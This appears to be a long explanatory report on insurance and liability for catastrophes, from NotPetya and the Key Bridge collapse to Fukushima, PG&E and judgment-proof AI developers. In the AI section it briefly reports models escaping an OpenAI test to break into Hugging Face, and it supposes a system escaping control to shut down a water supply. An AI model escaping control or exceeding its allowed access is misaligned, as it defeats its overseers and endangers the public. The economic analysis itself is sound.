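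Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims without calling on the guarantee. Its fund partly solves the problem Jaffee and Russell identified, that insurers cannot save in advance for a disaster. The American programme has no such fund and relies on charging policyholders after an attack, when some of them may still be recovering from it. Neither programme is meant to pay for a full-scale war.

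### When is a cyberattack an act of war?

Both the exclusions and the backstops depend on distinguishing between war, terrorism and ordinary crime. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread from companies in Ukraine to their networks abroad, and the American government estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

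The drug company Merck had more than 40,000 infected computers and estimated its losses at about $1.4 billion. It filed claims under property insurance policies that covered all risks not specifically excluded. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government or its agents. They argued that an attack by Russia's military was plainly hostile.

The New Jersey courts sided with Merck. An appeals court ruled in May 2023 that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and that an attack on an accounting-software company and its non-military customers did not count, even if a government had launched it out of hostility. Insurers had not updated the decades-old wording for cyberattacks. The parties settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Zurich, another insurer, had already settled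 a similar dispute with the food company Mondelez over losses of about $100 million.

The Merck claim also casts some doubt on the low loss ratio that Trout reports for cyber insurance in 2017. Merck claimed under property insurance, so its losses would not appear in that figure. Cyber insurers may have done well partly because property insurers had unintentionally covered the same danger.

In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers to write clearer exclusions into standalone cyber policies beginning or renewing from 31 March 2023. The policies had to exclude war and state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impaired a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. A policy could still pay if a foreign intelligence service stole one company's designs, but not if it disabled a country's hospitals and banks. Lloyd's was mainly worried about the second kind of attack, which could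 produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

Lloyd's also required a reliable way of deciding which state was responsible. Under model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association, the insurers' trade body, the insurer looks first to the government of the country where the damaged computers are. If that government takes too long or says nothing, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference from the evidence. Delay is a problem for customers. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya almost eight months after the attack, and a company with no working computers might not last that long without its insurance money.

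Insurers avoid the question of who attacked by excluding infrastructure failures. Cyber policies commonly exclude losses from an outage of electricity, telecommunications or the internet's main networks if the policyholder doesn't control the equipment. If hackers shut down a factory for three weeks by breaking into its computers, its cyber policy would probably pay for the lost trade. Whoever the hackers were, the policy would probably pay nothing if they instead cut off power to the whole region, which would hit every customer there at once.

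The terrorism programme fills little of this gap. It can reimburse insurers for cyber losses from a certified act, but only losses that the policy covers, so it doesn't override an infrastructure exclusion. Many attacks would not be certified anyway. Criminals who want a ransom are not usually trying to influence the government. NotPetya caused heavy losses in the United States, but its main target was Ukraine, and the Treasury would have struggled to describe it as an attempt to coerce Americans.

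The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, therefore wants a separate federal programme to reinsure cyber risk. In a May submission to the Treasury, it argued that cyber insurance had grown to more than $14 billion in premiums worldwide but had persistent gaps, which private reinsurers could not close. It urged the Treasury to recommend the programme to Congress in its June report on terrorism insurance. The programme remains a proposal, and the six main conclusions that the Federal Insurance Office published do not include that recommendation. The renewal bills extend the existing terrorism insurance programme, and the changes Legal Newsline lists in the House version concern how the Treasury certifies terrorism.

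The proposal may also be narrower than it sounds, because the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants the programme to focus on risks that insurers already cover. That would support the existing market but might leave the infrastructure failures that insurers exclude without cover.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

AI developers face some of the conditions that led insurers to withdraw from covering war and terrorism. Thousands of companies may rely on the same model, so a single flaw could harm them all at once, much as NotPetya spread through shared software. The number of people a failure could injure has no obvious limit. Insurers have no long record of serious AI accidents, and each new model makes the existing record less useful.

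Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models, similarly warned investors before its planned public share offering that it might not be able to buy enough insurance. According to the National Law Review, the company said in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could adequately cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is limited evidence, because companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

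The National Law Review compares the AI insurance market to the early cyber market. Older policies covered cyber losses without mentioning them, then insurers added exclusions, and specialised policies followed. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover only after September 2001, whereas they have begun to limit their exposure to AI before a catastrophe. This is prudent for insurers, but it could leave no insurance to compensate victims of the first AI catastrophe.

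The comparison is weaker for the wrongdoer. People whose houses burned in the Blitz could not usefully sue the German air force, and American courts have entered enormous judgments against al-Qaeda, which would not pay them voluntarily. Because the people most responsible were out of reach, governments that took on these losses were not sparing a solvent defendant from liability. An AI developer, by contrast, has offices, bank accounts and shareholders within reach of the courts, and the prospect of paying damages can affect how it acts before any harm occurs.

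A developer also controls many of the precautions, including how to test a model, how securely to store it, and whether to release it. OpenAI, for example, was running the test from which its models escaped to break into Hugging Face. Factory owners had no comparable influence over the danger of being bombed. A government promise to pay for AI catastrophes could therefore weaken a developer's incentive to take care far more than the War Damage Act weakened a factory owner's, unless the promise came with conditions or charges.

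Some AI disasters would fall between the two cases. For example, terrorists might use a developer's model to plan an attack after the developer ignored warnings that its safeguards were easy to bypass. The attackers may be dead or penniless, but the developer would still have money and could have made the attack harder. It would be more like the airlines in 2001 than a wartime property owner. The judge's refusal to dismiss the families' claims suggests that a developer could be liable even when someone else commits the crime. However, airlines had screened passengers for hijackers for decades, and courts might consider the duty of AI companies less settled.

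Less than two weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage because it feared that lawsuits would bankrupt an industry the country needed. Legislators might do the same for a major AI developer that caused a disaster while governments and businesses depended on its systems. A developer that expected this would have less reason to be careful, because it would treat its insurance limit as the most it could lose in a lawsuit, even if it owned many times as much.

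The existing terrorism programme would help little if an AI system caused the harm unintentionally. The law covers only acts that an individual committed to coerce the public or influence the government. An attack by terrorists using an AI system could meet that definition, but an accident in which a system escaped its developer's control and shut down a city's water supply probably would not. The victims would have to seek compensation from the developer or its insurers, or rely on whatever Congress chose to give them afterwards.

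## What could courts recover if national infrastructure were destroyed?

Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), a joint study with the University of Cambridge, estimates what a cyberattack on the American power grid might cost. In its scenario, hackers spend months inside the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. One day in July they disable the safety systems and make 50 generators burn out, which leaves 93 million people in fifteen states and Washington DC without power. Electricity returns to about half the area within three days and to 90% of it after two weeks. In the worst version, 100 generators fail and the same recovery takes four weeks.

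| | Two weeks | Three weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost national output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Direct losses of those without power | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Insurers pay | $21.4 billion | $40.0 billion | $71.1 billion |
| Part of that from suppliers' liability insurance | $2.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.2 billion |

Lost output is the gap between what the economy produces and what it would have produced without the attack. It is several times larger than the direct losses because factories elsewhere run out of parts and investors lose confidence. The two figures come from different models, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of the indirect damage. The burnt-out generators hardly affect the total, since insurers pay less than $2 billion to repair or replace them even in the worst version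 of the scenario.

Insurers would cover 7% to 9% of the lost output, mostly through policies that companies bought to protect their own property and income. Liability insurance for the suppliers of the generators, control systems and security software would cover less than 1%. Even that assumes, optimistically, that the power companies sue their suppliers and win about 90% of what they ask for. The power companies would receive that money, and the people who lost electricity would get none of it.

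Lloyd's calls the scenario extreme and says it is not a prediction. The study assumed, for example, that exports from the affected area would stop during the outage and consumption there would halve. It also assumed that insurers would treat the burnt-out generators as fire damage, which triggers cover for factories that lose their electricity. Claims under that cover were the largest insured loss in every version of the scenario, and the cyber exclusions that insurers have adopted since 2015 would probably shrink them. The study is therefore better evidence of how a loss would be divided than of its size or likelihood.

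Lloyd's (2023) later estimated that an attack on a major payments system would cost $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years. The American share, $1.1 trillion, matches the figure Trout compared with insured losses. Both figures are averages across three versions of the attack, with estimated worldwide costs ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Cyber insurers had collected just over $9 billion in premiums the year before.

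The probabilities in the 2023 study are hard to use. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening within five years, but also calls it a one-in-30-year event. A one-in-30 chance each year amounts to about a 16% chance over five years, so the two descriptions are inconsistent.

Lost output is also a poor estimate of what a court would award. It excludes the suffering of injured people, who can often sue for it, and includes many lost sales, which sellers usually can't recover in court.

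### Which losses would courts leave out?

Victims can lose in court even if the defendant can afford to pay them. In a blackout, the main obstacle would be the rule against recovering pure economic loss, such as sales lost by shops that suffered no physical damage.

The leading American maritime case is *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, which kept the ship out of service for two weeks. The plaintiffs had hired the ship but did not own it, and the Supreme Court did not let them recover their lost profits from the dock. Wiener (2022), a federal appeals judge, explains that such claims fail "absent physical injury to a proprietary interest", with a few exceptions. A proprietary interest usually means ownership of the damaged property, or rights over it close to an owner's.

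In March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six construction workers and blocking the port. On 25 August 2026, Judge James Bredar applied the rule to dismiss most of the outstanding claims for economic loss, as Simpson (2026) reports in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*. Longshoremen who lost work got nothing from the lawsuit, and neither did a sugar refiner or a shipping company whose vessels couldn't reach their berth. The city of Baltimore could continue its claim for a damaged water main under the river because it said it owned the main, but it could not claim for the economic effects of losing the bridge, which belonged to the state.

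The ruling ended at most 10 of the original 54 claims, because the parties had already settled or dropped the rest, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. But the defendants had invoked *Robins* since at least October 2024, and a claimant who expects to lose at trial will usually settle for less.

State courts often reach the same result on land. In 2015, a well at the Aliso Canyon gas storage site in California began to leak, and thousands of nearby residents moved out for months. Local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not sue the gas company for negligence when lost income was their only harm.

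Judges worry that liability for lost income would have no natural stopping point. The port closure hurt the longshoremen, the bars where they drink and the bars' suppliers. Some economists defend the rule because one company's lost sale is often another's gain. A ship that couldn't reach Baltimore might unload in Norfolk, Virginia, and the dockworkers there would earn the money instead. If a court charged the defendant for Baltimore's losses without subtracting Norfolk's gains, the defendant would pay more than the accident cost society.

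That defence is much weaker for a national grid. The area that loses power in the Lloyd's scenario accounts for 32% of American production, and companies elsewhere would not have enough spare capacity to make up for the lost output. Most of the lost income would therefore be a real loss to the country, but the rule would still exclude it.

Electricity companies have further protection. A utility's tariff, the list of prices and terms that its regulator approves, often rules out claims for ordinary negligence. Customers must then prove gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. Lloyd's found that these protections had survived frequent lawsuits and assumed that power companies would pay their customers almost nothing.

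New York courts tested the limits of this protection after a blackout on 13 July 1977 left most of the city without power for about a day. A grocery chain persuaded a jury that the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, had been grossly negligent, and recovered money for spoiled food and lost business. Julius Strauss, who was 77, failed to recover damages from the company. The blackout had stopped the electric water pump in his apartment building, and he fell on the dark basement stairs while going to get water.

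In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that Consolidated Edison owed no duty of care to Strauss, a tenant injured on his building's stairs during a blackout, even though the company had been grossly negligent. Strauss had a contract with the company for power to his apartment, but the power for the stairs was supplied under his landlord's contract. His injury was physical, so the rule against recovering pure economic loss did not bar his claim. The court rejected it to keep the company's liability within manageable bounds, since a blackout could injure millions of people. Judge Bernard Meyer dissented, partly because nobody had produced evidence that such claims would ruin the company.

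A defendant can also argue that someone else caused the harm. A deliberate crime may break the legal connection between a company's carelessness and an injury, unless the company should have foreseen the crime. In the September 11 cases, the parties disputed whether the companies should have foreseen the attacks.

Claims over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center survived that argument but still failed. Terrorists blew up a van in the public garage under the towers, killing six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public body that owned the complex, had rejected advice to close the garage to the public. In 2005, a jury assigned it 68% of the blame and the terrorists 32%. New York's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011, four to three. The majority held that the Port Authority's security decisions were a form of policing, for which it had governmental immunity.

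Government immunity matters here because governments own so much infrastructure. When levees failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, residents sued the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which had built them. A federal judge harshly criticised the Corps' work but dismissed the claims over the failed levees in 2008, because a 1928 law protects the federal government from liability for flood damage. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that waiving immunity might not make a government much more careful, since officials respond more to political pressure than to damages paid from public funds.

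Customers may sign away much of their claim in advance. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The cloud-outage insurer Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million, which is under 2% of the losses Delta claimed.

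Delta sued for gross negligence, among other things, because courts often refuse to enforce a contractual cap on damages against extreme carelessness. A Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. Delta's passengers had never agreed to a cap with CrowdStrike, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their lawsuit a month later, ruling that a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims. CrowdStrike was worth tens of billions of dollars and could have paid Delta in full, so the dispute is about what it owes.

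### Who paid for Baltimore's bridge?

Congress can also limit liability, as it did for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act and for shipping in the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851. A shipowner who did not know about the fault that caused an accident can ask a court to limit its liability to the value of the ship after the accident, plus any payment due for carrying the cargo. Because the limit depends mainly on the ship's remaining value and not on the harm, an owner whose ship sinks after destroying a bridge might owe less than one whose ship stays afloat.

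A few days after the Key Bridge fell, the *Dali*'s owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. A replacement bridge could cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, according to Maryland officials quoted by the ABA Journal, so the limit would have covered about 1% of that cost.

Maryland reached a final settlement with the two companies for $2.25 billion in May 2026. The state explains in the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) that it had examined the companies' resources and insurance limits and concluded that it could not recover more from them. The settlement therefore depended on the collectible amount, W, as well as on the damage.

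W was large because shipowners share their biggest losses. The *Dali* had liability insurance from a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, an insurer that shipowners own together. The International Group of P&I Clubs says its members pool claims up to $100 million, then buy reinsurance for the next $2 billion and another $1 billion above that. S&P Global (2024) gives the same total of $3.1 billion for a single claim. Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that the clubs have now reserved more than $2.8 billion for the *Dali*. No earlier accident had reached the last $1 billion of reinsurance.

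Maryland had also insured the bridge. Its insurer paid the full policy limit of $350 million within weeks, then recovered the same amount from the ship's side. The Justice Department settled separately for about $102 million over the federal government's response to the disaster, excluding the cost of a new bridge. These two recoveries and Maryland's settlement total about $2.7 billion. The families of the six workers also settled, for undisclosed sums.

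Container News' *Dali owners settle USD 2.25 billion Maryland claim* reports that the Justice Department estimates the total economic loss at $5 billion or more. That leaves more than $2 billion for others to bear. Taxpayers will pay much of it, since Congress agreed in December 2024 to cover the full cost of the new bridge, less whatever Maryland recovers. Businesses and workers whose claims failed under *Robins* must absorb their own losses.

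No court has decided whether the 1851 limit applied. Insurance Journal's *Maryland Reaches Settlement With Ship Owner, Operator Over Bridge Collapse* (2026) explains that in January 2026 Judge Bredar allowed both companies to argue for the limit at trial, although Synergy managed the ship without owning it. He postponed the June trial after a series of late settlements, according to Riviera. The companies had good reason to avoid a ruling, because an owner or manager who knew of a fault could lose the limit's protection. gCaptain's *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case* reports that federal prosecutors accuse Synergy of knowingly operating the *Dali* with unsafe modifications.

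Maryland may still recover more, because it plans to pursue the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which federal investigators also blamed. The ship's owner and manager have sued the shipbuilder. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed their case, and they have appealed, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### What happens when the damages exceed the insurance many times over?

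Japanese law sets no limit on what a nuclear plant operator owes after an accident. When an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, its operator, TEPCO, was strictly liable. The law exempts operators in exceptional natural disasters, but the government decided that the exemption did not apply.

TEPCO had to arrange ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima Daiichi site (about $1.5 billion at the time). Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the Japanese government provided this cover for a fee. In December 2023, the government raised its estimate of the cost of the disaster to ¥23.4 trillion (about $160 billion), so the cover was worth about 0.5% of the estimated cost. The estimate includes ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, ¥6.2 trillion for decontaminating land and storing the contaminated soil, and ¥8 trillion for dismantling the reactors.

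An ordinary company would have gone bankrupt, but the government set up a public body to advance TEPCO the money it owed. In 2012 that body took control of the company in return for ¥1 trillion of new capital, and it can now advance TEPCO up to ¥15.4 trillion. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are supposed to repay the compensation over several decades, partly from their customers' bills. The government hopes to recover the cost of decontamination by selling its TEPCO shares. Taxpayers pay for storing the contaminated soil and for the interest on the state's borrowing.

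Unlimited liability gave the victims a claim for their losses, but they could collect only because the state kept TEPCO in business. Without state support, such a claim is worth only what the defendant can pay. In a related lawsuit in 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion for failing to prepare for a tsunami. They could never have paid more than a tiny fraction of that. An appeals court overturned the award in 2025.

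In California, wildfire victims had to collect from a bankrupt electricity company. In November 2018, a worn hook on one of Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E's) transmission towers broke, and the falling line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Under California law, a utility is generally strictly liable for property that its equipment burns. PG&E had about $1.4 billion of liability insurance for that fire and about $840 million for a group of fires in 2017. It expected claims from all these fires to exceed $30 billion, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

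PG&E left bankruptcy in 2020 after agreeing to settlements worth $25.5 billion for fires it had caused. Insurers that had already paid customers for burnt homes accepted $11 billion for claims of about $20 billion. Local governments got $1 billion. The remaining $13.5 billion went to a trust for other victims, half of it in PG&E shares, so what they received depended partly on the company's share price. By 2024, the trust was paying about 70% of each approved claim.

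| | Estimated loss or claims | Insurance | Paid by the defendant's side | Borne by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Bridge | $5 billion or more | Up to $3.1 billion | About $2.7 billion in disclosed settlements, mostly from insurers | More than $2 billion, by taxpayers and by businesses and workers without a claim |
| Fukushima | ¥23.4 trillion | ¥120 billion, from the state | Repayments over decades | State advances of up to ¥15.4 trillion, repaid partly by other operators and customers |
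| PG&E | More than $30 billion | About $2.2 billion | $25.5 billion, including insurance | The rest, by victims and their insurers |

PG&E paid more than ten times its insurance coverage because it still had a valuable business after the fires. Northern Californians needed electricity and most of them could not change supplier, so investors were willing to lend to the company and buy new shares. TEPCO had captive customers too, but it also needed state support to survive. A software company might lose its customers within months of causing a disaster, so its W could fall much further.

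### How much of a trillion-dollar loss could victims collect?

Suppose a software supplier's carelessness shuts down much of the American grid for several months and costs the country $1 trillion. All the shares and sums in the following table are assumptions, chosen to show how the limits combine.

| | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | | $1,000 billion |
| Injuries, property damage and losses that follow from them | 15% of the total | $150 billion |
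| Legally claimable | Half of those losses | $75 billion |
| Collectible (W) | $5 billion of insurance and $45 billion of surviving assets | $50 billion |

The 15% is high compared with the Lloyd's scenario, in which insurers pay less than $3 billion for damaged generators and spoiled food even in the worst version. But uninsured damage would add to that sum, and a blackout of several months would kill and injure far more people than one of four weeks. The next step is to assume that contractual caps, immunity, and disputes over duty and causation defeat half of the claims for physical harm, though a more generous court might allow most of them.

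On these assumptions, victims with a valid claim would receive 67 cents for each dollar they were owed, while victims as a whole would receive 5 cents for each dollar they lost.

Making the supplier richer would help only a little. Even with $1 trillion, it would owe just $75 billion, because the rest of the loss would not be legally claimable. Letting victims sue for pure economic loss would add as much as $850 billion in claims, but the supplier would still have only $50 billion. If all the victims shared that money in proportion to their claims, people who suffered physical harm would get about 5 cents per dollar instead of 67. This supports the rule against recovery for pure economic loss, apart from any concern for fairness to the defendant, because the rule reserves the money for people who suffered physical harm when there is too little to pay everyone.

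The $45 billion figure for surviving assets may be too high, because the blackout would reduce the value of almost everything the supplier owned. If it held shares in other companies, those companies would have lost income too. It would also have to sell its buildings and patents when few buyers had cash. PG&E did not face this problem, because its fires left the rest of the American economy largely unharmed.

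The example also assumes that the courts still work, though Weil acknowledges that a disaster could leave none. The four-week blackout would probably leave some courts working. After Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana's governor suspended legal deadlines, and the New Orleans criminal court held no jury trials for about nine months, but courts in the rest of the country operated normally. If the whole national grid stayed down for a year, courts elsewhere could not take over. Even a victim who found a working court would need banks to transfer the defendant's money, and the banks might have no power either.

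## Why does a firm that could not pay spend too little on prevention?

In the blackout example, the supplier could pay only $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss. Its managers could work this out beforehand, so when they decided how much to spend on preventing a blackout, they would have a financial reason to count the $50 billion the company could lose, but not the other $950 billion.

*The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (J. S. Summers, 1983) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) turned this idea into a formal model. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of harm, but the company can't lose more than its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the danger and spend too little on making it safe.

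### How does the model work?

Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on precautions each year, *p(x)* the yearly probability of a disaster if it spends that much, and *H* the harm the disaster would do. Each extra dollar of precautions lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. The average yearly cost to society is the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p(x)H*

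Society would like the firm to choose the level of spending that makes this sum as small as possible, which economists write as *x\**. At that level, one more dollar of precautions prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

−*p′(x\*)H* = 1

Here *p′(x)* is the change in the probability when the firm spends one more dollar. It is negative, so the minus sign turns it into a reduction.

Under strict liability, the most the firm can pay is its collectible amount, W. It therefore minimises a different sum, where min(*H, W*) means whichever of the two is smaller:

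*x* + *p(x)*min(*H, W*)

If W is smaller than H, the firm stops spending at a level *x_W*, where one more dollar saves the firm itself exactly one dollar:

−*p′(x_W)W* = 1

At that point, another dollar would still save society H/W dollars. With H at $1 trillion and W at $50 billion, the firm stops when the next dollar would prevent $20 of harm. Because precautions have diminishing returns, the next dollar can prevent that much harm only if the firm has spent less than society would want. If even the first dollar would save the firm less than a dollar, it spends nothing. Shavell proves this pattern in a slightly more general model that also covers people who dislike risk. Care is zero when assets are very low, then rises with assets.

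The model assumes that victims can claim for all of H. In the blackout example, victims could legally claim only $75 billion of the $1 trillion, so even a supplier with unlimited wealth would have taken only that amount into account. The model also assumes that all of W is the firm's own money, so it ignores the moral hazard that arises when part of W is insurance.

A firm may also escape liability because nobody discovers that it caused the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this from inability to pay, because earlier writers had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" interchangeably. If victims trace the harm to the firm only half the time, it has a reason to count only half of every loss. A firm that is always caught but can't pay in full counts each loss up to W and ignores any amount above that.

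### Would the firm buy a $200 million safeguard?

Suppose an AI developer's system has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. The safeguard would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year, for a net gain to society of $800 million a year.

Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected payments by 0.1% of W. That is more than $200 million only if W is above $200 billion.

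Suppose courts applying a negligence rule require this safeguard and nothing more. A developer that has it then owes nothing, even if the disaster happens. Without it, the developer faces a 0.2% chance of losing W. The safeguard eliminates that expected loss, so it is worth buying if W is above $100 billion.

| W | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does the developer buy the safeguard? |
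|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| $150 billion | $150 million | $300 million | Only under negligence |
| $250 billion | $250 million | $500 million | Yes, under either rule |

Shavell shows that this advantage of negligence holds generally in his model. A firm that meets the negligence standard avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability taking care only makes liability less likely. Negligence can therefore give a firm enough reason to take proper care even if it could not pay for all the harm.

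This depends on courts knowing which safeguards to require. Weil argues that negligence law would make developers adopt only well-established safety practices, while strict liability would also reward them for finding better ones. This also depends on how courts treat causation. The safeguard would have prevented only half of the disasters. If the developer had to pay only for that half, its expected saving would fall to 0.1% of W, and it would need the same $200 billion as under strict liability.

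The ranking of the two rules can also depend on the kind of precaution. In Shavell's model, care takes effort instead of money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that when care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does. This doesn't happen in the example above, where the developer's spending hardly changes what victims could collect.

An all-or-nothing choice makes the $250 billion developer look more careful than it is. Suppose instead that the developer can spend any amount, and that each additional $200 million halves the probability. Under strict liability, it would choose as follows.

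| W | Yearly spending | Yearly chance of disaster | Average yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | nothing | 1 in 500 | $2 billion |
| $150 billion | $11 million | 1 in 520 | $1.9 billion |
| $250 billion | $159 million | 1 in 870 | $1.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $559 million | 1 in 3,500 | $0.85 billion |

The last row shows the level of prevention society would want, because a developer that could pay the full $1 trillion would take all of the harm into account when deciding what to spend. The developer with $250 billion spends less than a third as much and leaves the disaster four times as likely.

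### Why might the firm ignore the size of a disaster?

Some measures make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. The developer might limit how many power companies can depend on one copy of its system, so that a failure does $300 billion of harm instead of $1 trillion. With a 0.2% yearly chance of failure, the limit would save society an average of $1.4 billion a year.

A developer whose W is below $300 billion would have no financial reason to adopt the measure, even if it cost only a few thousand dollars, because either disaster would take everything it could pay. With a W of $400 billion, it would save 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million a year, which is a seventh of the benefit to society. Weil makes the same point about a system that kills a million people. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster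 could be.

The firm may even prefer the more harmful of two designs. Suppose one design has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $500 million a year from the first and $1 billion a year from the second. But a developer with a W of $50 billion can't pay more than that after either disaster, so it would expect to pay $500 million a year with the first design and only $50 million with the second. Limited wealth therefore makes rare, enormous disasters look cheap to the firm compared with smaller ones that happen more often.

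### Does the firm take on too much risk in the first place?

The developer also decides whether to run the system at all. Suppose the system earns it $500 million a year, before any spending on safety or liability, and benefits nobody else. Even with the safeguard, running the system costs society $1.2 billion a year ($200 million for the safeguard and $1 billion in expected harm), so the developer should shut it down.

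Under strict liability, a developer with a W of $150 billion runs the system without the safeguard, expects to pay $300 million a year in damages, and keeps $200 million. A developer with a W of $250 billion buys the safeguard and runs the system, expects to pay $250 million a year in damages on top of the safeguard's cost, and keeps $50 million.

A negligence rule doesn't solve this problem. A developer that complies pays $200 million for the safeguard and nothing for the remaining harm, so it keeps $300 million. It would run the system even if it could afford to pay the full $1 trillion. A rule that is better at getting the safeguard installed can therefore be worse at stopping a project that isn't worth its risk.

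Limited wealth also gives the firm less reason to buy insurance. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who might become liable for $100,000. If they insured the full amount, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they could not have paid themselves. In his model, a firm that is indifferent to risk buys no insurance if its assets are smaller than the possible harm. This may be another reason existing policies are so small. A law could require the firm to insure, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements improve care mainly when insurers can observe it.

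### What could make the firm more careful than the model predicts?

The economist T. Randolph Beard found that a firm with too little money to cover the harm it might cause can take too much care. Money that the firm spends on precautions is no longer there for victims to collect, so the victims in effect pay for part of the precautions. Suppose a firm with $100 million has a 90% chance of causing $110 million of harm, and can spend $50 million to cut that chance to 50%. The precaution prevents $44 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth its cost to society. The firm still buys it, because doing so lowers its expected loss from $90 million to $75 million, which is the $50 million it spends plus a 50% chance of losing the $50 million it has left.

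Trout notes that this matters little for catastrophes, because the victims' share of the cost falls as an accident becomes less likely. In the AI example, it would reduce the effective cost of the $200 million safeguard by only $200,000.

The owners' desire to keep the company alive matters much more. In the model, the company loses W in a disaster, but its shareholders can lose far more than its victims collect. Suppose a developer is worth $600 billion, mostly because investors expect large future profits. If a disaster drove its customers away, victims might be able to collect only $50 billion, but shareholders would lose $600 billion. Avoiding a 0.1% chance of that loss is worth $600 million a year to them, so they would want the $200 million safeguard even under strict liability.

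Trout describes a model of this motive by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. If lawsuits are the main threat to a firm's survival, it can take more care than society would want. If an unprofitable business is the greater threat, spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer, and the firm can take less care than the ordinary judgment-proof model predicts. Trout cites studies that link financial distress to less safe products and more workplace injuries, though a shortage of cash could also explain that link.

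The survival motive is a serious objection to using W alone to predict how careful a valuable and financially secure developer will be. But it gives the developer no reason to care how much larger a disaster gets once it is big enough to destroy the company. The motive is also weaker if the company would survive under the same owners.

Reputation has a similar effect, particularly when the likely victims are customers. People will pay more for a safer car, so a carmaker can profit from safety before anybody has an accident. Trout argues that strangers have no such influence. A bank that uses an AI system may care a lot about errors in its own accounts but have little reason to pay extra to protect a hospital in another country. An accident at one developer could also damage the whole industry's reputation, and that developer would bear only part of the damage.

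### What could make the firm less careful?

Competition can make a safeguard much more expensive for the firm than for society. Suppose that installing the $200 million safeguard delays a product and shifts $1 billion of profit to a rival. Customers still get a similar product, so the lost profit is mostly a transfer. But the developer counts it as a cost, which brings the total to $1.2 billion. Even a developer with $1 trillion, able to pay for all the harm, would refuse to install the safeguard because it would save only $1 billion in damages.

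Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the race between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. The developers might all prefer to spend more on safety, but none can trust the others to do the same. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* adds that the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger. Liability doesn't correct that mistake, because the developer would underestimate its expected damages too.

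Safety research raises a different problem because other companies can often use the results. Suppose five developers each run a system with a 0.2% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and $3 billion of research a year would halve the risk at all five. The research would reduce expected harm by $5 billion a year, but a developer that paid for it would save at most $1 billion a year in expected damages, even if it could pay them in full. Weil agrees that developers would probably spend too little on such research even if they expected to pay for all the harm their systems caused, and suggests prizes and subsidies to make up the shortfall.

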